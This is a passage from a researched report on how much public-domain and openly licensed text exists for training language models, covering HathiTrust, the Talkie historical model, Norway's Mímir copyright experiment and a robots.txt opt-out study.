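A high score means that the model predicted the text poorly. The typical score falls from about 2.5 for seventeenth-century books to 1.4 for those from the mid-nineteenth century and 1.0 for those from the mid-twentieth. OCR errors probably contribute to the higher scores of older books, as do old spellings and vocabulary, and the score cannot distinguish between these causes. The lowest score, 0.03, was for a column from a patent index that repeats "General Electric Company." A developer that kept only the most predictable paragraphs would keep a lot of similarly repetitive text.

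### How much remains in other libraries

HathiTrust is the best place to look for more, because it combines scans from many libraries. CDL's *HathiTrust Membership and Infrastructure*, from the California Digital Library, gives its size as more than 19 million volumes. Readers in the United States can open about 38% of them in full, and readers elsewhere about 24%. If the average volume is as long as Harvard's, then:

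19 million × 38% = 7.2 million volumes

7.2 million × 221,000 tokens = 1.6 trillion tokens

The table shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions.

| Volumes counted | Volumes (millions) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| All that US readers can open | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Those that readers elsewhere can open | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| US total, without the Harvard volumes already released | 6.2 | 1.4 |
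| The same, if a third are duplicates | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| English volumes among those | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The number of volumes is fairly reliable. An older HathiTrust count of 7,048,962 public-domain volumes out of 17.6 million is close to the figure used here. The volumes that readers can open also include a small number licensed by their copyright owners, which HathiTrust put at nearly 20,000 out of 5 million in 2015.

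The duplicate rate is a guess. Only 4% of Harvard's volumes were surplus copies, but Harvard, Michigan and California all bought the same standard works, so the rate across libraries must be higher. HathiTrust's older statistics list about two volumes for every title, which limits the duplicate rate to around half. This limit is loose because a ten-volume history also counts as one title. The average length is also uncertain, since HathiTrust holds many government documents and periodicals, which may be shorter or longer than Harvard's books. The last row assumes that English makes up the same share as it does at Harvard.

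Even 0.9 trillion tokens would add a lot to the supply of open data, about three times the distinct text in Comma's trillion-token training run. But much of it would be in German, French and other languages, and most would be at least a century old. The developers of TypewriterLM, a model of English from before 1913, took only about 53 billion tokens from the Harvard books, according to Lowry-Duda and colleagues. Strict requirements for date and language can exclude three quarters of a collection.

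HathiTrust does not hold every scanned book. Google has said it scanned more than 40 million, and European national libraries also have large collections. Common Corpus already includes some of this text. These collections overlap with HathiTrust, so adding the totals would count many books twice, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap.

The supply also grows slowly, by roughly 1% a year. HathiTrust's *Collections* lists 78,950 volumes from 1930 that entered the US public domain in 2026. If they match the average length of Harvard's volumes, they contain about 17 billion tokens.

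### American books that nobody renewed

A faster way to get newer text is to find US books from 1931 to 1963 whose owners let the copyright lapse after 28 years. The New York Public Library converted many of the registration records into searchable data and estimated that owners did not renew the copyright on 65% to 75% of books registered from 1923 to 1964. These books cover the Depression, the Second World War, early computing and the discovery of DNA's structure. Harvard's collection has very few of them. Only about 1% of its volumes are dated from the 1930s through the 1950s, because Harvard let Google scan mainly books old enough to be safely out of copyright.

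Other libraries also let Google scan newer books, so many books whose copyrights have lapsed are already among the about 12 million volumes that HathiTrust keeps closed. Reviewers only have to check the copyright records for these books. If the books match the average length of Harvard's, every 100,000 that reviewers clear would add about 22 billion tokens, more than ordinary copyright expiry adds in a year.

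Checking is slow because the reviewer has to establish that a record does not exist. For a gardening manual from 1948, the copyright owner would have had to renew in 1975 or 1976. The renewal might be under the author's name, a widow's married name or the name of a company that later bought the publisher, and the title may differ slightly from the one on the cover. Renewals from before 1978 are in printed catalogues. Scans of these are online, but OCR errors can hide an entry from a search.

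A book whose copyright was not renewed may still contain protected material. A chapter may have appeared earlier in a magazine that renewed its own copyright, and photographs in the book may belong to someone else. The lack of a renewal also doesn't put most foreign books in the public domain. Since 1996, US law has restored copyright in many foreign works that lost it because nobody renewed it, provided they were still protected in their home countries. A novel published in London in 1948 is therefore likely still protected in the US, even if its publisher never filed anything there.

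HathiTrust employs an expert review team to do this research. Mistakes could be expensive for a developer, because anyone who renewed a copyright also registered it and can claim statutory damages. It is therefore sensible to leave out every doubtful book, although this will exclude many that are in the public domain.

### How contracts restrict public-domain scans

A library may own a public-domain book and have a scan of it but be unable to give the scan to an AI company. Google paid for much of the scanning, and its agreements limited what libraries could do with their copies. Libraries had to prevent others from downloading the files in bulk for commercial use.

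When HathiTrust held about 8 million volumes, the research funding programme Digging into Data reported that researchers could get the texts of around 120,000 public-domain volumes immediately. For up to 2 million more, the researcher's institution had to sign an agreement with Google. The restriction on more than 90% of the public-domain texts therefore had nothing to do with copyright.

These terms are over a decade old, and Google has since become more flexible. Cargnelutti and colleagues thank the Google Books team for having "cleared the way" for the Harvard release. But they released the text under a noncommercial licence at first, and users had to accept further terms and give their contact details. They described this as a way to build relationships with users. Oddly, a company looking for training data faced restrictions on this text that it would not have faced if it had copied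 the same words from a printed book.

HathiTrust is also widening access for some uses. Vautour (2026), in *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books*, reports that HathiTrust and two partners have received $5 million over five years to provide AI tools and verified texts. The services are for academic and noncommercial work, including training specialised language models.

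These limits are weaker than copyright in one respect, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and scanning a page creates no new US copyright. A company that broke a library's terms could be sued for breach of contract, but not for statutory damages. A company that received the text from someone else might face no claim at all. But few developers who chose old books to avoid lawsuits would want to build a training set on that basis.

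The arrangement favours Google, which keeps its own copies of everything it scanned. Google can train on millions of public-domain books without asking any library, while its competitors have to negotiate for the same texts or scan them again.

### Why AI companies still buy printed books

Anthropic chose to have its own books scanned, and most of the books it bought were not old. Court documents from the *Bartz* case describe an internal programme called Project Panama that aimed to "destructively scan all the books in the world". SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post investigation of the documents, reports that Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships at Google Books, in February 2024, and that it spent tens of millions of dollars on books. Contractors cut up the books, scanned them and sent them for recycling. Contractors' proposals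 mentioned between 500,000 and 2 million books over six months.

The cheapest way to scan a book is to cut it up first. Published prices for this method start at about ten cents a page, or $37 for a book of 367 pages, the average length at Harvard. Scanning a bound book can cost more than ten times as much, because a person or machine has to turn the pages. A customer with a million books would surely pay less than the published price. Companies also have a legal reason to destroy the paper, since Judge Alsup's approval of the scanning relied on each digital copy replacing a printed one.

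In summer 2026, a more dramatic version of the story spread online. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in the TechRadar article *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* that AI firms were destroying "ultra-rare books". SmarterArticles looked for evidence that companies had shredded the last copies of eighteenth-century works and found almost none.

The best-documented request, however, was mostly for recent books. 2077AI, which describes itself as a non-profit foundation for open data, emailed a list of 3,001 books to an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem, in the Netherlands, who took it for spam. According to SmarterArticles' summary of Fortune's account, most of the titles came out in 2020 and 2021 from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Routledge. The list identified the books by ISBN, a numbering system that publishers adopted around 1970, so a buyer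 who relies on ISBNs cannot request an eighteenth-century edition.

Journalists have found signs of similar buying by Amazon. TWiT's *How AI Companies Are Destroying Rare Books to Train Their Models* (2026) summarises an interview with Emmanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media, who used a tracking device to follow a book to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. The tracker is good evidence of where the book went, but on its own it cannot show what happened inside the building or whether the book was rare by a librarian's standards.

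Some rare books may still have been lost. Goldin (2026) points out in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* that no record shows which titles the companies destroyed, and that sellers seldom know who the final buyer is. An obscure local history from the 1970s could disappear without anyone noticing. But a company that wants only the text has little reason to pay collectors' prices, particularly for a book that Google or a library has already scanned.

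The purchases are better evidence about the value of newer text. Buyers probably want the newer books for their subject matter, since a model can learn about mRNA vaccines or current tax law from a recent academic book but not from a nineteenth-century one. TWiT reports that developers prize books printed before late 2022 because they contain no AI-generated writing, but that cannot explain why anyone would pay for a monograph from 2021, since Harvard's nineteenth-century books contain none either.

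This evidence is limited because Anthropic said it wanted every book, and a company that already has the old ones will naturally spend its money on the rest. A single list of 3,001 titles is also weak evidence about the industry. Developers evidently see some value in old books too, since OpenAI and Microsoft helped fund both releases of the Harvard collection, and Meta helped fund the second. But the free books did not remove the need for modern ones, which Anthropic was willing to pay tens of millions of dollars to get.

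## Talkie: a model trained only on text from before 1931

In written evidence to a House of Lords committee, dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that training only on public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet "the needs of today's citizens".

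OpenAI's reason was that copyright covers almost every kind of expression, including government documents and snippets of software code. But US federal documents and much code are free to use. OpenAI compared training on everything with training only on very old books. It left out the option of adding newer text that is free to use, which the Common Pile project later tried.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) came close to running OpenAI's experiment in *Introducing talkie*. Alec Radford was the lead author of the papers on OpenAI's first two GPT models. The three built Talkie for scientific reasons that had little to do with copyright. They wanted to know whether a model could anticipate events and inventions later than its training data, and how much of what researchers believe about language models is true only of models trained on web text.

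### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie has 13 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because that is the current limit of the US public domain for published works. These sources are slightly broader than those OpenAI described, but they leave out recent federal reports and all openly licensed work. Talkie is therefore a test of old text, and a developer using all the open data available today would have much more.

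For comparison, the team trained a second model on FineWeb's filtered web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Differences between the two models should therefore come from their training text.

Talkie scored lower than its twin on average. It did about as well on core language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The remaining half comes from questions that a well-read person in 1930 could have attempted. The team published these results as a chart without exact scores, so it is hard to say how close the two models were on language understanding and arithmetic.

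Another group, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), published exact scores for Talkie in *A Language Model from 1913*. They also tested their own model, TypewriterLM, which they trained on text from 1700 to 1913, and two modern models, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | ARC, easier questions | ARC, harder questions | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in old prose |
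|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| Talkie | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but scored only one point higher on the original HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes. Qwen3-4B, with less than a third of Talkie's parameters, beat it by 16 to 22 points on the three original tests. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 140 times as much text, so this gap reflects what a company can do with the whole web more than the quality of each old page.

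The last column comes from an experiment on why historical models do badly. Luo and colleagues first removed the HellaSwag questions that depend on modern life, leaving questions about activities such as cooking and fishing, but this barely changed any model's score. They then had Claude rewrite about 2,000 of the remaining questions in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen3-4B lost 12 points and ended up less than two points ahead of Talkie. Much of Talkie's apparent weakness in everyday reasoning therefore comes from unfamiliar wording. The weakness would still matter to a company selling the model, because its customers write modern English.

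The knowledge gap also reverses on questions about Talkie's own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give the right answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones, using 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Talkie chose correctly on 44% of the knowledge and reasoning questions, and its twin on 34%. On questions that involved filling in missing phrases and sentences, Talkie scored 40% and its twin 18%.

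Part of this lead may come from memorisation, because Talkie may have trained on the passages that contain the answers. Underwood and colleagues picked many of their texts from Harvard's Institutional Books, and Talkie's developers credit the group behind that collection as one of their sources. *Chronologic* checked four modern models for memorisation, but not Talkie. When models had to write their own answers, commercial ones did better than those trained only on historical text.

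### How much scanning errors cost

Levine and colleagues suspect that Talkie's remaining weaknesses come from the subjects that old texts cover and the mistakes OCR software makes in reading them. To measure the effect of the mistakes, they trained models on different versions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary OCR text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the OCR text raised this to 70%.

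These losses are large, but nobody can convert them into points on the tests above. Levine and colleagues call the percentage "performance" in one place and "learning efficiency" in another, without defining either term. They also do not say how much of the gap between the twins comes from OCR.

Newer OCR systems based on language models are more accurate than those the Talkie team used, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. That would ruin a model limited to text from before 1931, so the team is building its own OCR system. A developer that only wants to avoid copyright claims can treat an inserted modern fact as an ordinary error, and could use the newer systems now to recover some of the lost performance.

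### Learning to program from examples

Talkie's training data ends before the first electronic computers, so it contains no computer programs. The team tested whether historical models could learn Python, a programming language released in 1991, from examples in the prompt. They gave each model a few randomly chosen Python functions followed by a new problem, and counted the problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

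The historical models did far worse than matching models trained on the web, which includes a lot of code. They improved only slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

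Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the model had 100 attempts and changed only one character, so luck is also a reasonable explanation.

To reduce copyright risk, a developer might hope to train on old text and supply modern facts in the prompt. The coding test is the nearest evidence on how well that would work, and it is discouraging. There is also little room for new material, since Hugging Face's *talkie-web-13b-base-hf* gives the twin's limit as 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. However, programming is an unfair test of open data, because a developer has no legal reason to leave out code, which was a strength of the Comma models.

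Talkie can also give confident answers about things that did not exist in 1930. In *Introducing talkie*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports asking its chat version for a picture of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, an image format written as code. Talkie replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback along the Rhine.

OpenAI was right, then, about a model trained only on very old books. Levine and colleagues expect to do better with more text. In April 2026 they planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to match the original ChatGPT, though that chatbot dates from 2022. They do not appear to have released the larger model by December. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) still described Talkie as one of the largest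 models of its kind.

### Later text in the training data

Some text from after 1930 got into Talkie's training data. When Levine and colleagues asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his legislation, though with some wrong dates. It can also produce details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

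The team had tried to prevent this with software that removed documents containing word sequences typical of later periods. Later text can still get into the training data if a library's catalogue misdates a document, or if a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. A filter that judges whole documents may easily miss a three-page introduction to a long novel.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model to periodicals in the Harvard collection. One leak was about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other was about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue may record the year a journal began, so a 1964 volume of a journal founded in 1890 can be mistaken for a nineteenth-century text.

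Little knowledge from after 1930 seems to have leaked into Talkie. Luo and colleagues asked its chat version about 1,025 events from after 1930. It gave correct information about 0.9% of them, and never with the right year as well. But this test measures recall, and a model can train on a protected text without being able to answer questions about it. Even for events from before 1931, Talkie recalled only about half under the same lenient marking.

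A leak is also not necessarily an infringement. A government report from 1964 is in the public domain, and so are many American books from the 1940s whose owners never renewed the copyright. A 1990 introduction to *Moby-Dick*, however, is almost certainly protected. A developer worried about copyright can use dates as a useful first check, but also needs to check the rights to each volume and the material that later editors added.

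### Turning Talkie into an assistant

For post-training, developers normally use examples from paid writers or from another chatbot. Levine and colleagues wanted to avoid ready-made examples, because they would teach Talkie modern facts and modern ideas about how an assistant should behave. They used three steps instead:

1. They took questions and answers from old reference works with a regular structure, including cookbooks, dictionaries, etiquette manuals and guides to writing letters. An entry in a cookbook, for instance, easily becomes a request for a recipe and a reply.
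2. They generated new requests, such as summarising a document, and had Talkie answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and training made the preferred kind more likely. Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with Talkie, selected the better ones and trained Talkie on them.

The first step uses only public-domain text, but that was not enough to produce a good assistant. After the second step, an earlier, smaller version of Talkie began to answer in the numbered lists typical of modern web articles. The team hopes to use historical models as judges instead of Claude once they are good enough.

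Post-training made Talkie much better at answering questions. In the test by Luo and colleagues, the pretrained version correctly described and dated 3% of events from before 1931, and the chat version did so for 35%. Claude could have supplied some of these facts in conversation, but most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer at all. But in the multiple-choice comparison by Underwood and colleagues, the chat version scored lower on knowledge and reasoning than the pretrained version, 25% against 44%.

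Luo and colleagues kept almost all modern writing out of TypewriterLM's answers. Each answer could use only words from a particular passage published before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write questions itself. This produced about 288,000 more examples after another language model filtered out the bad ones.

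This restriction may have weakened the model. The better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a historical model less than half its size that had learned from a modern model's unrestricted answers. On a separate instruction-following test, the version trained on the larger set did about as well as Talkie on three of four measures. Using old text for the answers is therefore practical, although both teams still needed modern models for part of the process.

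### Whether Claude's help brings in other people's copyright

Willison calls models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright works "vegan". He thinks the pretrained version of Talkie qualifies but the chat version "isn't entirely pure", because non-vegan models helped shape it.

To prove infringement under US copyright law, an owner has to show that the new work contains protected expression from the old one, not just that it descends from it. In an early ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* in November 2023, Judge Chhabria dismissed a claim that all of Llama's output infringes the books Meta trained it on. If other courts agree, Claude's conversations with Talkie would infringe only if they reproduced something recognisable from a protected work. The judging step is even less risky, because a rating such as 3 out of 5 contains no text from anyone's work.

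Claude's side of the conversations may have no copyright owner either. In 2025, a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work must have a human author. A developer can therefore train a model on protected books, defend that as fair use, and then use the model to generate almost unlimited text that is probably free of copyright in the US.

Some such text is still risky. If a developer asked a chatbot for 10,000 legal questions and the chatbot closely paraphrased Westlaw's headnotes, the developer would be in much the same position as Ross, whose contractors wrote such questions by hand. A developer can reduce the risk by asking for material on general subjects and comparing the results with likely sources. No court appears to have decided a case about training one model on another's output, so the Common Pile team was cautious but reasonable in avoiding such text.

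Contracts may be a more immediate problem. Anthropic and other AI companies restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models. Anthropic supported Talkie with funding and computing power, so it is unlikely to object, but a start-up building a rival assistant could not expect the same treatment.

Claude's role in training Talkie is a larger problem for the idea that open data can replace protected works, because Anthropic used copyrighted books to train Claude. If courts made that kind of training unlawful or very expensive, developers using open data would also lose the models they use to evaluate responses and generate training conversations.

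### The shortage of tasks for post-training

Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that developers of open models were lucky with pretraining, because volunteers, scientists and programmers had already put vast amounts of text online for other reasons. Post-training has no equivalent, Hall writes: "Pretraining consumes documents, while posttraining consumes tasks."

This is especially true of agents, models that carry out work in several steps. Developers train them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the approaches that succeed. According to Hall, such a task needs a setting that the developer can reset, a goal, tools, and a way to grade the result. If a developer wanted to train an agent to organise a conference, old letters and programmes would show what past organisers produced, but the developer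 could not restore the bookings and budgets they worked with or test whether a different plan would have succeeded.

Software is the main exception, because programmers keep old versions of their code, describe the faults they want to fix, and write automatic tests. Even so, very little of this material is ready to use. SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had the necessary description and tests, and only 2,294 of those became working tasks. OpenAI later paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and the programmers flagged more than two thirds for serious problems. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found faults in about a sixth of those.

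Copyright explains little of this loss. The projects were open source, but they lacked records that nobody had made or software that would still run. A developer using open data is therefore short of labour here more than legal permission, and its competitors have the same problem. Large companies can pay to fill the gap. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that other new AI labs have bought private datasets from brokers and hired large engineering teams.

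The title of Hall's essay is too strong for simpler kinds of post-training. In 2023, employees of the software company Databricks wrote about 15,000 instructions and answers, which the company released under an open licence. Talkie's developers found usable examples in old cookbooks. But neither source would teach a model to repair a large program or plan a trip, the sorts of jobs customers expect an assistant to do in 2026.

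Hall and Feuer both work on Marin, a project that develops models in public, and its latest results suggest that the gap is not permanent. In October 2026 the project released a model called Snowball. Feuer reports that it matches GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of downloadable models, and is 9 to 15 months behind the best downloadable models of similar size. Marin publishes the code and data for both stages of training, so others can inspect and repeat the work. But it takes most of its pretraining text from the same web archives as other developers, and many of those pages are under copyright. Snowball shows that a non-profit can assemble good post-training data in public, but not that a company could do so without relying on protected text.

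### Whether copyright steers developers towards biased text

In her 2018 article *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, the law professor Amanda Levendowski argued that copyright can make AI more prejudiced. She reasoned that developers who fear a lawsuit will choose "biased, low-friction data", meaning text that is easy to get and unlikely to lead to a claim.

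One of her examples is the archive of emails from Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed in scandal in 2001. A federal regulator published the emails during its investigation, and researchers have used them ever since, although most of the people who wrote them worked for that one company. Another example is the public domain, which in 2018 covered US books published before 1923. Few publishers of that period gave much space to women or to people who were not white. Levendowski concluded that courts should treat training as fair use, so that developers could choose more representative modern works.

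The historical models support her description of old text. *TimeCapsule* (2026) maps how a model trained on Victorian English relates 50 terms connected with civilisation and empire. "Progress" appears close to "conquest", "dominion" and "missionary", whereas in a modern model it appears close to "improvement" and "machine". Such maps distort some distances, and the researchers chose terms connected with empire, so the contrast suggests prejudice but does not measure it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives a more direct example, because its models, trained on Polish text from before the end of 1918, reproduce antisemitic writing. Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie, too, can produce offensive text.

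There is also evidence that old collections leave people out. Underwood and colleagues first chose books at random from the Harvard collection, then searched for under-represented perspectives and added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. A developer can correct a test of 187 texts this way, but not a training set of 260 billion tokens, because publishers of the time printed too little by the missing writers.

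The text's age is probably not the whole explanation, since modern text also contains prejudice. In 2016, researchers found that word associations learned from Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The fair test would be to run the same bias measurements on Talkie and its twin, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

Historians answer that they need the prejudice. *TimeCapsule* argues that a Victorian model without its racial and imperial assumptions would be useless for studying how those assumptions formed. *Wieszcz-XIX* defends keeping the antisemitic text on similar grounds. This is a good reason to build such models for research, but it does not help someone who asks an assistant for advice about hiring or medicine.

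A developer could instead try to train the prejudice out afterwards. For Talkie, that would mean asking Claude or paid writers to give offensive answers low scores, which would bring in modern judgement. This post-training can change what a model writes in most conversations, but it is less certain to remove the underlying associations.

Levendowski described the data more accurately than she predicted developers' behaviour. The largest companies copied modern text instead of turning to old books, and relied on the fair use defence she recommended. The pressure she described mainly affects developers that decide not to take the risk of relying on fair use. Even they need not depend on old books, which supplied only about 2% of Comma's trillion training tokens.

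## Norway's test of removing copyrighted books and newspapers

Talkie and its modern twin were trained on entirely different text, so comparing them cannot show which kinds of copyrighted work contribute most to a model's performance. Norway's Mímir project tested this more directly by training models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, then adding newspapers, non-fiction and fiction separately.

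The project began after Norwegian rights holders asked the government in November 2023 to pay them for the use of their work in training AI. On 8 December, the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library to investigate, according to *The project "MIMIR" on copyrighted content* by NTNU, a technical university in Trondheim. NTNU and the University of Oslo joined the project. They had six months to collect the text, train the models, write the tests and report the results.

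### How the project compared models

The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) describes two main collections. The base collection has 40 billion words and leaves out restricted books and newspapers. The extended collection includes them and has 82 billion words.

The base collection is not open data. It seems to include ordinary web pages, most of which are under copyright, and text from some newspapers that had already agreed to let the library use it for language technology. A developer that used only open data would lose most of this material too, and Mímir did not measure that loss.

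The team trained a model with seven billion parameters on each collection, using the design of Mistral 7B, a freely downloadable model from the French company Mistral AI. Each model trained on about 160 billion words. The team then trained a second pair, starting from Mistral 7B itself instead of from scratch. They tested all four models on 28 tasks covering nine skills, including reading comprehension, factual knowledge, common sense, Norwegian grammar, summarising and translation.

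The comparison was not completely fair, even though both models had the same training budget. The base model went through its collection four times and the extended model went through its larger one only twice, so some of the base model's disadvantage may come from training on less varied text, regardless of copyright status. The extended collection also has 42 billion more words, but the restricted books and newspapers account for only about 26 billion of them. The rest may be text in other languages, because the team balanced the languages in each collection.

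When trained from scratch, the extended model ranked above the base model in all nine skills. When both started from Mistral 7B, the extended model ranked higher in four skills, lower in three, and tied in two. The library calls the difference between these two Mistral-based models very small and did not check whether it was statistically significant.

This second result suggests that Norwegian books and newspapers add little once a model has learned from enough other text. It offers limited support for using only open data, because nobody outside Mistral knows what its model was trained on, and even the "base" version may have learned from protected books.

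The team also post-trained all four models on 5,000 instruction examples. Their scores rose by similar amounts, so post-training did not make up for the missing text.

### What newspapers and books each added

To separate the effects of different kinds of text, the team made nine copies of the base model it had trained from scratch and trained each on about 25 billion more words from a different selection of protected works. The table shows some of the results, with the extended model in the first row for comparison. The changes are percentages of the base model's average score, so a 6% gain would raise a score of 50 to 53.

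| Protected text added | Size (billions of words) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, from the start of training | 42 | +6.7% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9 | +6.4% |
| Books originally written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22 | +5.5% |
| Non-fiction books | 12 | +3.2% |
| Fiction books | 5 | −1.4% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly all of the gain, although the library's books contained twice as many words as its newspapers. Adding non-fiction to the newspapers raised the score by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

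The measured gains over the base model are probably somewhat too high. Each copy received 16% more training than the base model, and the project had no control model given the same extra training on ordinary text. This does not affect the ranking of the copies, which is the more useful result.

### Why fiction lowered the score

The model trained on extra fiction wrote the most varied text but did worst on grammar and punctuation. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate whose *Septology* runs for hundreds of pages without a full stop. A model trained on such prose may score poorly on punctuation tests even if it writes well.

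The experiment's design also put fiction at a disadvantage. The fiction collection was small, so the model was trained on it about five times, and the last part of its training included nothing else. A commercial developer would normally mix novels with other text throughout. A better test would remove fiction from the extended collection and train a new model from scratch. The library estimates that testing every kind of text this way would need about five times the computing power. Mímir had already used 270,000 hours of processor time.

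The nine skills did not include storytelling. The library says it lacked proper ways to assess creative writing in Norwegian and that its tests may favour commercially valuable tasks. The fiction model came first in variety of language, the only skill on which novels had an obvious advantage. Mímir is therefore reasonable evidence that novels do little for a model that sorts customer reviews or answers factual questions, but very weak evidence about a model that helps people write stories.

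If the first finding holds for other languages, it can help developers reduce their legal risk, because novels are especially likely to lead to claims for statutory damages or market dilution. A company building an assistant for tax or engineering questions could leave out modern novels and probably lose little.

### What Norway agreed to pay

The government used Mímir's results to justify paying for newspapers. On 19 December 2025 the National Library signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets the price at 45 million kroner (roughly $4.5 million) a year, rising with inflation. If the library uses about as much newspaper text as Mímir did, that is around five kroner per thousand words each year.

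The contract covers only text, and only from newspapers more than one year old. The library may give the finished models to the public for free, but it may not share the newspaper text, so a Norwegian start-up can build on the library's models but would need its own deal with publishers to train a different one on that text. The contract also forbids specialised models that deliver news services, which would compete most directly with the newspapers.

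A publisher can withdraw its articles from future training, but models the library has already released stay available. If so many publishers withdraw that the remaining text is no longer representative, the library can renegotiate or end the contract.

Norwegian copyright law also helps with owners who are hard to find, because it allows an approved organisation to license works by people it does not represent. If the authorities approve Kopinor, the contract will cover freelance journalists who never joined any of its member groups. Kopinor must also pay most claims that owners bring over uses the library has paid for. If the law turns out not to cover non-members, the two sides split the cost of non-members' claims. This is much stronger protection than a Fairly Trained certificate.

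The library released its first models trained on this text on 10 August 2026, in both written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reports that the library used the newspapers in pretraining and later training. The newspapers received their first 45 million kroner in September, as part of a record payout described in Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*.

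The contract allows the library to start from another developer's model and does not address that model's training data. Norway could therefore pay its newspapers in full while building on a foreign model trained on unlicensed books. In that case, Mímir's results with Mistral 7B suggest that the newspapers would add little to the scores.

Kopinor and the library have negotiated a similar contract for books, but the government's 2027 budget, presented in October 2026, includes money only for the second year of the newspaper contract. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), the heads of Kopinor and two associations of publishers and authors protest that the government is abandoning its project halfway. They argue that books contain long, complex arguments and specialist knowledge that newspapers lack.

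Their members would receive the money. Mímir's results give their case limited support, since non-fiction added almost nothing once a model had been trained on the newspapers. But they could still be right, because most of Mímir's tests probably did not require a model to follow an argument over hundreds of pages, which is where books should help most.

### The Swiss study of sites that block AI crawlers

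A website can tell automated crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what happens when a developer respects these requests. Respecting them is a much weaker restriction than using only open data, because a page stays in the training set unless its owner objects. Most bloggers and small businesses never object, so their copyrighted pages can still be used.

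The team, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, started with FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that outperformed the Common Pile in an earlier comparison. They removed every site that blocked AI companies' crawlers in January 2025, even if it had allowed them when the pages were collected. This removed 8% of the tokens. The team then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version, using 100 billion tokens each.

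The filtered model averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the unfiltered model averaged 42.5%. The filtered model's lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Without it, the unfiltered model would be 0.3 points ahead. Both models scored close to chance on some tests, including about 20% on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five possible answers. The study therefore found no measurable loss from filtering, but a modest loss could easily go undetected in models this small.

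On a separate set of factual questions, the filtered model did worse with facts taken from tables and lists, and with false statements written to mislead language models.

Fan and colleagues then removed another 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had opted out. The average score barely changed, whereas in Mímir newspapers mattered more than anything else. But news made up only about 4% of the filtered English collection, while Mímir gave one model 25 billion words of newspapers at the end of its training. English also has many other sources for the same facts. Norwegian has far fewer, and newspapers are an important source of modern, carefully edited Norwegian. Removing newspapers would probably do more harm to a model in a small language than to one in English.

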